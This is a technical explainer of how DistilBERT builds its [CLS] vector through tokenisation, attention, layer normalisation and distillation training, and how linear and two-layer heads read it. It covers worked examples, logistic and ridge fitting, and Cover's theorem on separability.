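# What the [CLS] vector of DistilBERT represents and how a linear head reads it

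## How DistilBERT turns a text into a vector of 768 numbers

DistilBERT is a small English language model that converts text into lists of numbers but does not write text. Programs use these numbers to sort a text into a class, such as favourable or unfavourable, or to give it a score. Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models and maintains software for running them, released DistilBERT in October 2019. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) presents it as a smaller and faster version of BERT, which Google researchers had published in 2018.

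Both models are encoders, a type of transformer (a neural network built around an operation called attention). An encoder outputs one vector, or ordered list of numbers, for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Each of DistilBERT's vectors has 768 numbers. To compute a token's vector, an encoder can use every token in the text, including those that come later. The models behind chatbots are mostly decoders, which can use only that token and the ones before it.

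In both BERT and DistilBERT, a marker called [CLS], short for "classification", goes in front of every text. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) chose the final vector at that position, the [CLS] vector, to represent the whole text in classification tasks. A program usually drops the other output vectors and passes this one to a small head, which computes the class or the score. [CLS] is not a word and has no meaning of its own, so any information its vector holds about a particular text must enter during the computation.

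### Tokens and embeddings

*Transformer Teardown* (2024), an engineer's blog post, traces the text "I love ice cream" through a DistilBERT that had further training on labelled film-review sentences, and shows numbers from each stage. The post's rebuilt model gives the same final score as Hugging Face's software to the last printed digit (0.9998 for "positive"), so its arithmetic can be trusted.

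First, a program called a tokenizer lowercases the text and splits it into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,522. It keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into several pieces. In *Top Down Introduction to BERT* (2020), a tutorial notebook, "kungfu" becomes "kung" and "##fu", where the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. The tokenizer then adds [CLS] at the front and a separator, [SEP], at the end. The ice cream review becomes six tokens: [CLS], "i", "love", "ice", "cream" and [SEP], with the identification numbers 101, 1045, 2293, 3256, 6949 and 102.

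These numbers are only labels for rows in a learned table. Each row is a vector of 768 numbers, called the token embedding. A second learned table has one row for each position in the text, up to 512, the longest input the model accepts. Hugging Face's *DistilBERT* documentation lists these sizes. DistilBERT adds the two vectors entry by entry and normalises the result. Without the position vectors, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would give the same [CLS] vector, because nothing else in the model records word order.

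For [CLS] in the example, the first three entries of the token embedding are 0.040, −0.010 and −0.020, and those of the position embedding are 0.018, −0.024 and −0.036. Adding the two embeddings and normalising the result gives 0.355, −0.139 and −0.225. The [CLS] vector that enters the first layer is the same for every text, because [CLS] is always the same token in the same position.

### How attention brings the text into [CLS]

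Six layers follow, identical in design but each with its own learned weights. A token's hidden state is the vector the model holds for that token after a given layer. In each layer, the attention step moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward step then transforms each token's state separately. Information about the words can therefore reach [CLS] only through attention.

Here x₀ is the hidden state of [CLS] as it enters a layer, and xᵢ is the hidden state of token i, counting [CLS] as token 0. The attention step has 12 parallel parts called heads, which are unrelated to the classification head at the end of the model. In each attention head, learned linear maps turn x₀ into a query q and each xᵢ into a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, all of which are vectors of 64 numbers.

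q = W_Q x₀ + b_Q  kᵢ = W_K xᵢ + b_K  vᵢ = W_V xᵢ + b_V

The query and the keys settle how much each token contributes. For every token, the head takes the dot product of q and kᵢ (multiply matching entries, then add up the products) and divides it by √64, which is 8. A softmax then turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one:

aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / 8) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / 8)

The values settle what each token contributes. The head's output for [CLS] is their weighted mixture:

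c = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scores for the six tokens of the review are 0, 0, 2, 0, 1 and 0. The weights are then about 0.07 each for [CLS], "i", "ice" and [SEP], 0.52 for "love" and 0.19 for "cream". The value vector of "love" therefore gets slightly more than half of the weight in the sum that this head passes to [CLS]. A token with a large weight can still have little effect if its value vector is close to zero.

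The model joins the 12 mixtures end to end, which gives 768 numbers again, applies one more linear map, and adds the result to the state that [CLS] already had:

y = LayerNorm(x₀ + W_O [c⁽¹⁾; c⁽²⁾; … ; c⁽¹²⁾] + b_O)

That is one complete attention update for the [CLS] position, as Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_distilbert* implements it. Adding x₀ lets a layer build on the earlier state instead of replacing it, so information can accumulate over the six layers. If the software has padded a short text with filler tokens to match a longer one in the same batch, it sets the filler's scores to minus infinity. The softmax then gives the filler zero weight, so it doesn't contribute to the [CLS] vector.

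Dividing attention into heads has a large effect on the mixture. *Transformer Teardown* first runs the calculation with one undivided head, for teaching purposes, before moving to the 12 heads. In the single-head version, the [CLS] row puts practically all its weight on [CLS] itself, and the next largest weight, on [SEP], is less than one part in a trillion. The working model never computes these weights, so they are not evidence that [CLS] receives nothing from the text. They are so lopsided because the undivided score is the sum of the 12 separate heads' scores, which makes the softmax far more extreme than in a typical head. With separate heads, one head can draw mostly on "love" while another draws on [SEP].

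The second step of the layer, the feed-forward network, expands the 768 numbers of y to 3,072, passes each through a curved function called GELU, and maps them back to 768:

f = W₂ GELU(W₁ y + b₁) + b₂

GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. Because GELU is nonlinear, the effect of two inputs together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. A model needs this to represent "not good" as something other than "not" plus "good". The layer ends by adding f to y and normalising again.

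The information [CLS] receives changes from layer to layer. In the first layer, the states of the words carry no context, so the value vector of "ice" is the same before "cream" as before "age". The query of [CLS] is also the same for every text, and only the keys and values differ. Each layer updates all tokens in the same way and at the same time, so by the second layer the state of "ice" includes some information from "cream", and the query of [CLS] depends on the text. From then on, [CLS] combines states that already contain information from other tokens.

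*MaxPoolBERT* (2025), a paper on improving BERT's text classification, writes the whole computation as a chain of functions, one for each layer, followed by an operation that keeps only the first token's vector. The chain has 12 layer functions for BERT and six for DistilBERT. DistilBERT's final [CLS] vector for "I love ice cream" begins 0.362, −0.132, 0.035 and ends 0.440, 1.067, −0.193. The first two entries are close to their starting values, but this is probably a coincidence, since the vector goes through 12 rounds of addition and rescaling.

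### The last step: layer normalisation

The operation that produces these final numbers is layer normalisation, and it puts limits on what they can be. Call its input x, which is the sum y + f from the sixth layer. The model first computes the mean μ and the variance σ² of the 768 entries of x, then shifts and rescales each entry:

x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant, 10⁻¹², that prevents division by zero. The entries of x̂ always sum to zero, and their squares sum to 768, or less by a negligible amount. The model then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. With γ for the 768 gains, β for the 768 shifts and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the final hidden state is

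h = γ ⊙ x̂ + β

Training fixes γ and β once, and they are the same for every text and every token. Only x̂ depends on the input.

This step removes the overall size of x, so doubling every entry of x would leave h the same. If one text is "more positive" than another, the difference must therefore lie in the pattern of the entries rather than in their total magnitude before the gain. Because the entries of x̂ have a fixed sum and a fixed sum of squares, raising one entry requires others to change.

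The shift β adds the same constant to a given entry for every text, so an entry has to be compared with its usual value over many texts before anyone can call it high or low. In the ice cream example, the second-to-last entry of the [CLS] vector is 1.067, which is large next to its neighbours. The same entry is between 0.56 and 1.15 in the final states of all six tokens. Some of that may be a constant that every text gets, and some may reflect what the tokens of this text have in common, but one text is not enough to tell them apart.

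### What DistilBERT leaves out of BERT

BERT passes the final [CLS] state through an extra layer, called the pooler, before a classifier receives it. Sanh and colleagues removed the pooler, so h in the formula above is DistilBERT's output at [CLS]. They also removed the token-type embeddings, a third set of input vectors that BERT uses to mark whether a token belongs to the first or second of two sentences. A DistilBERT input can still contain two sentences, but only the [SEP] token between them shows where the first ends.

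By far the largest cut was to the number of layers.

| | BERT-base | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 6 |
| Entries per hidden state | 768 | 768 |
| Attention heads per layer | 12 | 12 |
| Inner width of the feed-forward step | 3,072 | 3,072 |
| Token-type embeddings | yes | no |
| Pooler | yes | no |
| Parameters (learned numbers) | 110 million | 66 million |
| Average score on GLUE, a set of language tests | 79.5 | 77.0 |
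| Time for one test set on a CPU | 668 seconds | 410 seconds |

DistilBERT has about 66 million parameters. The token table holds 30,522 × 768 numbers, about 23.4 million, and the position table another 0.4 million. Each of the six layers has about 7.1 million, two thirds of them in the feed-forward step. Almost all of the reduction from BERT-base comes from removing six layers, since the pooler would have added only 0.6 million parameters and the token-type embeddings fewer than two thousand.

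DistilBERT's hidden states have the same width as BERT's, so Sanh and colleagues could initialise it with the weights from every second layer of BERT before training it to imitate BERT's output. They report that it keeps 97% of BERT's performance, but the loss varies by task. On SST-2, which involves telling positive from negative film-review sentences, accuracy fell only from 92.7% to 91.3%, so half the layers seem to be nearly enough for judging tone. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 69.3% to 59.9%.

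DistilBERT is an old model by now. ModernBERT, from 2024, accepts 8,192 tokens where DistilBERT accepts 512, and *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on a Turkish encoder, lists the other main changes: a different method of encoding positions, and layers that alternate between attention to nearby tokens and attention to the whole text. EuroBERT, mmBERT and Ettin have followed. The Ettin project trained encoders and decoders on the same data with matching designs, and according to *NeoMME* (2026) the encoders came out ahead on classification and retrieval, the decoders on generating text. Small encoders have improved as well. Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ModernELECTRA*, report a GLUE score of 86.0 for a model with 31 million parameters, less than half of DistilBERT's, and quote 84.7 for BERT-base. (Sanh and colleagues' lower figures come from a different way of averaging and testing,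 so the two sets should not be mixed.)

People still use small encoders in 2026 because many jobs need only a label or a score, and need it often. Shtopko and colleagues list these uses as classification, finding names in text, re-ranking search results and producing vectors for search. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, adds spam filtering, rating the urgency of support tickets, choosing which tool an AI agent should call, and checking whether a generated answer is safe to show. Roitman puts the time per decision at 10 to 70 milliseconds for specialised models and half a second to five seconds for a large language model, though the gap depends a good deal on hardware and text length. DistilBERT is still available for download. Hugging Face's *DistilBERT release* page shows 17 million beside the basic English version, apparently the number of downloads.

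### Dimension, direction and feature

Each of the 768 entries does not necessarily represent one property of the text, such as its tone or topic, so it helps to distinguish dimensions, directions and features. A dimension is one numbered entry of the hidden state, such as entry 12. A direction is a weighted combination of entries. A feature is a property of the text that the hidden state carries, such as whether a review is favourable. Usage of "feature" varies, and *Behind the pipeline*, a chapter of Hugging Face's online course, applies the word to the hidden states themselves.

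The difference is easiest to see with two entries in place of 768. Each text is then a point on a sheet of paper, with dimension 1 as its horizontal position and dimension 2 as its vertical position. Here are four imaginary reviews:

| Review | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable, of a film | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| Favourable, of a book | −1 | 3 | 2 | −4 |
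| Unfavourable, of a film | 1 | −3 | −2 | 4 |
| Unfavourable, of a book | −3 | 1 | −2 | −4 |

Neither dimension alone is enough to tell whether a review is favourable. From left to right along dimension 1, the points are unfavourable, favourable, unfavourable, favourable, so no cut-off separates the two groups, and the same is true of dimension 2. But the sum of the two entries is 2 for both favourable reviews and −2 for both unfavourable ones. The sum is a reading along a direction, here the diagonal that rises to the right, with weights (1, 1). The other diagonal, with weights (1, −1), gives the difference, which separates film reviews from book reviews.

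This small space represents both features exactly, each along its own direction, but neither feature has its own dimension. Dimension 1 is half the sum plus half the difference, so it changes with both the verdict and the kind of work under review, and no single name would fit it. With other numbers, the features could have lined up with the axes, and dimension 1 could then be called the "favourable" entry. The definitions don't determine which of these cases a trained model resembles.

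In DistilBERT a direction is a list w of 768 weights, and the reading of a hidden state h along it is the dot product

w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈

A single dimension is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0.

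## How a linear head computes a score

The simplest way to get a judgement from the [CLS] vector is to measure the vector along one direction and add a constant. A linear head does only this. With h for the [CLS] vector, the score is

s = w·h + b

The 768 weights in w and the constant b, called the bias, are the head's only learned numbers, 769 in all. After training, these numbers are the same for every text.

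As an invented example with four entries instead of 768, let h = (1.0, −0.5, 2.0, 0.3), w = (0.4, −0.6, 0.1, 1.0) and b = −0.5.

| Entry | Value | Weight | Contribution (value × weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The contributions sum to 1.2, and adding the bias gives a score of 0.7. Entry 3 is by far the largest but contributes the least because its weight is only 0.1. Entry 2 is negative but raises the score because its weight is also negative.

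### The score as a position along a direction

The reading w·h depends on both the length and the direction of w. Doubling every weight would double w·h but leave the direction unchanged. The position of h along that direction, called its projection, is w·h divided by the length of w. In the example, w has length √(0.4² + 0.6² + 0.1² + 1.0²), or about 1.24.

If a classifier picks one class for positive scores and the other for negative ones, the boundary between the classes is the set of vectors whose score is 0. This boundary is a line for vectors with two entries and a plane for vectors with three. For vectors with 768 entries it is a hyperplane, a flat surface with 767 dimensions. The boundary is perpendicular to w, and changing b moves it along w without tilting it. The example vector is on the positive side, at a distance of 0.7 / 1.24, or about 0.57, from the boundary.

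Moving a vector parallel to the boundary does not change its score. If h changes to (4.0, 1.5, 2.0, 0.3), entry 1 contributes 1.2 more than before and entry 2 contributes 1.2 less, so the score is still 0.7. With 768 entries, there are 767 independent directions in which h can move without changing the score. Two texts with the same score can therefore have very different [CLS] vectors.

### From a score to a class or a rating

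For a choice between two classes, software usually converts the score into a probability with the sigmoid function:

p = σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and the example's score of 0.7 gives about 0.67. Applying a sigmoid to a weighted sum is called logistic regression. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains that the score s is then the natural logarithm of the odds p / (1 − p). Since e^0.7 is about 2, the example's odds are about two to one in favour. Raising entry i by 1 multiplies the odds by e^wᵢ, whatever the other entries are.

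In the textbook's example, the inputs are six properties of a film review that a person picked by hand. The number of positive words has a weight of 2.5 and the number of negative words has a weight of −5.0. With the other four properties and the bias included, a review with three positive and two negative words has a score of 0.833, which corresponds to a probability of 0.70 that the review is favourable. A linear head on DistilBERT uses the same formula, but nobody picked its 768 inputs by hand, so its weights don't correspond to named properties.

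With more than two classes, each class k has its own weight vector wₖ and bias bₖ, and therefore its own score sₖ. A softmax, the function that also produces attention weights, turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

With several classes, one input can count for some and against others. Jurafsky and Martin give an exclamation mark a weight of 3.5 for "positive", 3.1 for "negative" and −5.3 for "neutral". The mark is strong evidence against a neutral review but barely helps distinguish positive from negative. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax output unchanged. The boundary between two classes is where their scores are equal, and it is again flat.

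A two-class head can have one output or two. With two, the probability of class 1 is σ(s₁ − s₀), the same probability that a single output with weights w₁ − w₀ and bias b₁ − b₀ gives. The two-output version has 1,538 learned numbers instead of 769, but it can draw only the same boundaries. The probability of 0.9998 for "I love ice cream" means that the "positive" score was about 8.5 higher than the "negative" one.

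For a rating, the score itself can be the output. When a DistilBERT classifier has a single output, Hugging Face's code trains it to reduce the squared error (s − y)², where y is the rating that a person gave. Nothing keeps s within the rating scale, so an enthusiastic review can get 5.4 out of 5. Roitman describes two heads that avoid this. The simpler one puts the score through a sigmoid and stretches the result to fit the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5 that is 1 + 4σ(s), which turns a score of 0.7 into a rating of 3.67. The more elaborate one, an ordinal head, learns a threshold θₘ for each rating m above the lowest:

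P(rating ≥ m) = σ(w·h − θₘ)

This places several parallel boundaries across a single direction. The distances between them can differ, so going from a score of 4 to 5 may take a larger change in the vector than going from 3 to 4.

### Fitting the weights on a frozen encoder

To fit a linear head on a frozen encoder, a program runs each labelled text through DistilBERT once and stores the [CLS] vector. It can then fit the head with ordinary statistical methods, using only the labels and the stored vectors, which form a table with one row per text and 768 columns. Researchers call the head a linear probe when they use it to test whether the vector contains information about a given property.

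Logistic regression chooses the weights that minimise the cross-entropy, which for one text is −ln of the probability that the head gives to the correct class. If the text in the four-number example really is positive, its loss is −ln 0.67, or 0.40. If it is negative, the loss is −ln 0.33, or 1.10. Gradient descent reduces the total in small steps. With y = 1 for a positive text and y = 0 for a negative one, each step changes every weight according to

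wᵢ ← wᵢ − η (p − y) hᵢ

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The bias changes in the same way, with 1 in place of hᵢ. Suppose the example text is positive and η is 0.1. One step then moves the weights from (0.4, −0.6, 0.1, 1.0) to about (0.433, −0.617, 0.166, 1.010) and the bias from −0.5 to −0.467. The score rises from 0.7 to 0.91 and the probability from 0.67 to 0.71. The third weight moves most, simply because the third entry is the largest. For this reason it is common to rescale the columns to a similar range before fitting.

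Jurafsky and Martin point out that this loss is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum, as it can when training a network of several layers. But the loss has no minimum if a flat boundary separates the training texts perfectly, because doubling all the weights and the bias then raises the probability of every correct label. For example, doubling a correct score of 0.7 to 1.4 lowers its loss from 0.40 to 0.22. The weights can therefore grow without limit. The usual remedy is to add a penalty λ‖w‖² to the loss, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is a number the experimenter chooses.

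Ridge regression combines the same penalty with squared error. It suits ratings, and it can also fit two classes coded as −1 and 1. With hₙ and yₙ for the vector and rating of text n, it minimises

Σₙ (w·hₙ + b − yₙ)² + λ‖w‖²

and a single calculation gives the best weights:

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Each row of X is one text's vector minus the average vector, y lists the ratings minus the average rating, and I is the identity matrix. If X has only one column, the formula reduces to w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ). For example, if two texts have centred entries of −1 and 1 and centred ratings of −2 and 2, the weight is 2 without a penalty and 1 with λ = 2. A larger λ makes the score depend less on each entry, and so less on chance patterns in the training texts.

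This formula doesn't work on DistilBERT's final vectors when λ = 0. Layer normalisation makes the entries sum to zero before the gain and shift, so any 767 entries of h determine the remaining one. The matrix XᵀX therefore has no inverse, however many texts there are, and infinitely many combinations of weights and bias give identical scores on every text. Among these combinations, the penalty selects the one with the shortest w.

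A common way to choose λ is cross-validation. In the ten-fold version, a program splits the training texts into ten parts and fits ten heads, each on a different set of nine parts. It then averages the heads' errors on the parts they were not fitted on. It repeats this for several values of λ and keeps the one with the lowest average error. The final check needs a separate set of texts that were not used to choose λ.

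### What a flat boundary cannot separate

A linear head can separate two groups of vectors only if no weighted average of one group coincides with a weighted average of the other. Exclusive-or, or XOR, is the standard failing case. Yang (2025), in *XOR, perceptron, and Multi-layer Neural Networks*, a set of lecture slides, defines it as true when one of two conditions holds but not both. Irony gives a rough example. A review is favourable if it praises the film sincerely or complains about it ironically, and unfavourable if it complains sincerely or praises ironically. Suppose the vector has one entry for praising words and one for irony, each 0 or 1:

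| Praising words | Irony | Favourable? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | b |
| 1 | 0 | yes | w₁ + b |
| 0 | 1 | yes | w₂ + b |
| 1 | 1 | no | w₁ + w₂ + b |

The two "yes" scores add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the two "no" scores. A correct head would need the "yes" total to be positive and the "no" total to be negative, so no choice of weights can work. A straight line can produce 14 of the 16 ways to label these four points with two classes, all except XOR and its reverse (*The XOR Problem*, a chapter of an online course).

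A two-class head has the same difficulty separating moderate reviews from extreme ones if warm praise and harsh criticism lie at opposite ends of one direction, because the average of the two extremes then falls among the moderate reviews.

Whether this limit affects a real property depends on the encoder. If the vector had a third entry that was 1 only for ironic praise, the weights (1, 1, −2) and a bias of −0.5 would give scores of −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which are all correct. DistilBERT's feed-forward steps are nonlinear and can compute such combinations before the vector reaches the head. So if a linear head fails, the [CLS] vector may still contain the information, but arranged so that no flat boundary can separate the classes.

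### DistilBERT's standard head is not linear

The documentation inside Hugging Face's code describes its DistilBERT classifier as having "a linear layer on top of the pooled output". It is easy to conclude that the classifier computes w·h + b from the [CLS] vector. In fact the code applies two layers, with a nonlinear function between them:

u = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)  s = W₂u + b₂

W₁ is a table of 768 × 768 weights, so u again has 768 entries. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. During training only, dropout also sets randomly chosen entries of u to 0, which discourages the last layer from relying on a few of them.

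The 768-to-768 layer has 590,592 parameters, and the final two-class layer has 1,538. Together they have 592,130, which is 770 times as many as the 769 in a single-output linear head. Hugging Face's ready-made sentiment classifier, the example in its DistilBERT documentation, has this two-layer head.

The extra layer makes up for the missing pooler. According to a reply in the forum thread *Classification Heads in BERT and DistilBERT for Sequence Classification*, BERT's classifier adds only one linear layer, but the vector it receives has already passed through another inside the pooler. Between these two layers, BERT also has a nonlinear function, tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. BERT's usual classifier is therefore not a linear readout of the final [CLS] state either. Unlike BERT's pooler, which comes with pretrained weights, DistilBERT's extra layer starts from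 random weights for every new task.

In the standard head, the weights in the last layer multiply the entries of u, not those of the [CLS] vector h, so they can't be interpreted directly as weights on the entries of h. Although both vectors have 768 entries, weight 12 has no special connection to entry 12 of h.

Nor does an entry of h have one fixed weight overall. A small network of the same form shows why. Cinar and Gaussier (2020), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, reproduce a well-known solution to XOR from the textbook *Deep Learning*, which amounts to

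s = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

For the four rows of the irony table, this gives 0, 1, 1 and 0, which matches XOR. Raising x₁ raises the score by the same amount while x₁ + x₂ is between 0 and 1, but lowers the score once the sum is above 1. Whether x₁ counts for or against a favourable verdict therefore depends on x₂.

For any one text, though, DistilBERT's head can still be taken apart exactly. Some entries of u are positive and the rest are 0. As long as that pattern stays the same, the head behaves like a linear one whose weight vector is

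w(h) = Σⱼ vⱼ W₁[j], summed over the positive entries of u

Here W₁[j] is row j of W₁, and vⱼ is the weight of entry j in the last layer (for two classes, the difference between its two weights). The score is the sum of the entries of h multiplied by their effective weights, plus a constant, as in the four-number example. Another text can have a different pattern and therefore different effective weights. With BERT's tanh, the effective weights change gradually from text to text instead of staying constant within regions. A user who wants one weight per entry that holds for all texts has to train a linear head on h from the bare encoder.

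### Cover's theorem and small training sets

A linear head on 768 entries can fit almost any labeling of a small set of texts, even though its boundary must be flat. Cover's theorem, named after a paper by Cover (1965), gives the exact number of labelings it can fit. An earlier report, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964), credits many other authors with proofs of the central formula.

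The theorem concerns N points in d dimensions. There are 2ᴺ ways to divide them into two classes, and the theorem gives the number of these labellings that a flat boundary can produce. It assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignments. In a plane, for instance, no three may lie on one line. The number of separable labellings is then

C = 2 [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d) ]

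where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of n. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. Take a labelling of the old points that some flat boundary can produce. If one such boundary can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. If none can, the new point's side is already settled and the old labelling gives rise to only one.

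In a plane, the formula gives all 8 labellings for three points and 14 of 16 for four, which agrees with the XOR count. For six points, it gives 32 of 64, or half.

DistilBERT's vectors have d = 768. With the constant b, a linear head can produce every labelling of up to 769 points, and half of all labellings of 1,538 points. The change from nearly all to nearly none is abrupt. At 1,400 points the formula gives more than 99.9% of labellings, and at 1,700 fewer than one in 20,000. (Because layer normalisation confines the final [CLS] vectors to a hyperplane of 767 dimensions, the exact figures for them are 768 and 1,536.)

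Suppose someone tosses a coin for each of 500 reviews and trains a linear head to predict the results. If the reviews' vectors are in general position, a head exists that gets all 500 right, even though the tosses had nothing to do with the reviews. A perfect fit to 500 real quality labels is therefore no evidence that the [CLS] vector represents quality. Reed and Marks (1999) explain in *Neural Smithing* that too few examples leave the boundary underconstrained and unlikely to work well on new ones.

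Cover also worked out how slowly this uncertainty shrinks as training texts are added. A new point is ambiguous if some boundaries that fit the training points put it in one class and others put it in the other. For arbitrary but separable labels, Cover's formula implies that about half of new points are still ambiguous after 2,300 training texts, and about a tenth after 8,500.

The theorem concerns arbitrary labels, so it does not predict how well a head will do on real ones. Reed and Marks note that two well-separated clusters remain separable however many points they contain. Cover's report leaves out this kind of clustering and the tendency of training methods to place the boundary midway between the classes. Both can make a head more reliable than the count suggests, as can a ridge penalty. Rules of thumb for the number of training examples are therefore loose. Reed and Marks mention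 three or more per dimension for linear regression, which would mean at least 2,304 texts here. *Curse of dimensionality*, a post on the pattern-recognition blog 37steps, describes and then questions a rule of two per dimension that people drew from Cover's work. Accuracy on texts outside the training set is better evidence of a head's reliability than any such ratio.

DistilBERT's two-layer head can fit arbitrary labels to far more examples than a linear head can. Kowalczyk's *Counting function theorem for multi-layer networks* extends Cover's count to networks with a hidden layer and gives a maximum capacity of two examples per connection weight. For a hidden layer of 768 units with 768 inputs each, the maximum would be about 1.2 million examples, which is hundreds of times the linear head's 1,538 and more than most labelled collections of text contain. This number is only a rough guide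 to DistilBERT's head, because Kowalczyk's units output only 0 or 1, unlike ReLU units.

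## What pretraining leaves in the [CLS] vector

When the encoder is frozen, a linear head can use only the information that pretraining left in the [CLS] vector. During pretraining, a model learns from text that people haven't labeled. DistilBERT is pretrained largely to imitate BERT, so BERT's training affects DistilBERT too.

### How BERT's training acts on [CLS]

BERT's main pretraining task is masked-word prediction, in which it guesses hidden tokens from the rest of the text. In the standard recipe, given in *Predict and Reconstruct* (Boukhari, 2026), the training program picks each token with a probability of 15%. It replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a [MASK] token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. A prediction head then turns the final hidden state at each picked position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The loss is again the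 cross-entropy, with the original token as the correct class.

Sanh and colleagues give the example "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful [MASK]". BERT-base assigns high probabilities to "day" and "life", and lower ones to many other words that would fit, such as "future", "story" and "world". Predicting the masked word well depends on grammar, topic and tone, so training leads the model to encode information about all three in the hidden states at masked positions.

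The masked-word loss does not train BERT to summarize the text in the final [CLS] vector. The program never masks [CLS], and each guess depends only on the final state at the masked position. Earlier [CLS] states do affect the guesses, because other tokens can draw on them through attention in the next layer. All positions also share the same weights, so the last layer processes [CLS] with linear maps that training has adjusted for words.

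BERT's other pretraining task, next-sentence prediction, does use the [CLS] vector. BERT receives two passages separated by [SEP]. In half of the pairs, the second passage followed the first in the source text, and in the other half it came from elsewhere. The pooler and a two-class head use only the final [CLS] state to classify each pair, so that state must contain some information about whether the passages belong together. Checking for a shared topic is probably enough to classify many pairs, so the task does not require a detailed summary.

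### DistilBERT's three losses

Sanh and colleagues left out next-sentence prediction. They trained DistilBERT by distillation, in which a small model, the student, learns to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one, the teacher. The teacher was BERT-base. The student's total loss is a weighted sum of three parts:

L = α₁ L_teacher + α₂ L_masked + α₃ L_cos

L_teacher compares the two models' guesses. With tᵥ and sᵥ for the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, it is

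L_teacher = −Σᵥ tᵥ ln sᵥ

If the hidden word in the example is "day", ordinary masked-word training rewards only the probability the model gives to "day". The teacher's probabilities also show that "life" fits almost as well and "story" fits better than most words. To give these smaller probabilities more influence, both models divide their scores by a temperature T before the softmax. Suppose three words have scores of 4, 3 and 0. With T = 1, their probabilities are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. With T = 2, the default in the training code, they are 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08.

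L_masked is BERT's masked-word loss. The training program picks new positions to mask each time it uses a text, and according to the training guide, Hugging Face's *Distil* (2019), it picks rare words more often than common ones.

L_cos compares hidden states. With h for the student's state at a token and g for the teacher's state at the same token, it is

L_cos = 1 − h·g / (‖h‖ ‖g‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The loss is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular, whatever their lengths. The guide's example commands use loss weights of 5 for the teacher's probabilities, 2 for masked words and 1 for the cosine, or 0.33 for each.

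### The target for DistilBERT's [CLS] vector

Sanh and colleagues describe the cosine loss in one sentence that does not specify which layers or tokens it covers. The training code in Hugging Face's *[distillation] big update w/ new weights* (2019) compares the last layer's hidden states from both models at every position that is not padding. Since each training text begins with [CLS], the loss covers [CLS] too.

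This gives DistilBERT's final [CLS] vector a direct target, BERT's final [CLS] state, which BERT's pooler and next-sentence head read during BERT's pretraining. DistilBERT can therefore inherit some of the effects of next-sentence prediction without being trained on that task.

The student probably learns only part of what BERT's [CLS] state represents. The code averages the cosine loss over all positions, so in a text of 128 tokens [CLS] accounts for less than 1% of it. The training texts are also coherent passages, not pairs from different sources, so the student has little chance to learn how BERT's [CLS] state changes when two passages don't belong together. The program also discards texts of 11 tokens or fewer, so the student never trains on very short texts like "I love ice cream", which has six tokens.

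The teacher-probability loss also applies at [CLS], because by default the code compares the two models' probabilities at every position, not only at masked ones. BERT was not trained to predict a word at [CLS], so its probabilities there are not a meaningful prediction. Learning to match them still makes DistilBERT's [CLS] vector depend on BERT's.

The cosine loss compares the states entry by entry. A student with the same information in a different order would get a high loss, so training pulls each entry of DistilBERT's vector towards the same entry of BERT's. The starting weights have the same effect, because the code copies BERT's embeddings and six of its 12 layers (1, 3, 5, 8, 10 and 12). A finding about one entry of BERT's vector may therefore apply to the same entry of DistilBERT's, but only a test on DistilBERT can confirm it.

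### Which parts of the training matter

Sanh and colleagues measured the effect of each part by pretraining again without it and comparing average GLUE scores. The full model scored 77.0.

| Change to the training | Effect on the GLUE score |
|---|---|
| No teacher probabilities | −2.96 |
| No cosine loss | −1.46 |
| No masked-word loss | −0.31 |
| All three losses, but random starting weights | −3.69 |

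The two losses that involve the teacher matter far more than the masked-word loss. This is plausible, because the teacher's probabilities already contain most of the information the masked words could provide. The 0.31-point drop in the average GLUE score without the masked-word loss may be chance. A 2.8-point change on just one of the nine GLUE tasks would shift the average by that much, and DistilBERT scores 2.8 points higher than its teacher on one of them, WNLI.

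Copying BERT's layers has the largest effect. One likely reason is that DistilBERT's training was short. It took about 90 hours on eight graphics processors, or 720 processor-hours, compared with about 24,600 for RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT from 2019. A student starting with random weights would have to use those 720 processor-hours to learn much of what BERT's weights already contain.

The scores come from models that Sanh and colleagues fine-tuned on each task, so they do not measure what the [CLS] vector contains straight after pretraining. Researchers use linear probes to measure that.

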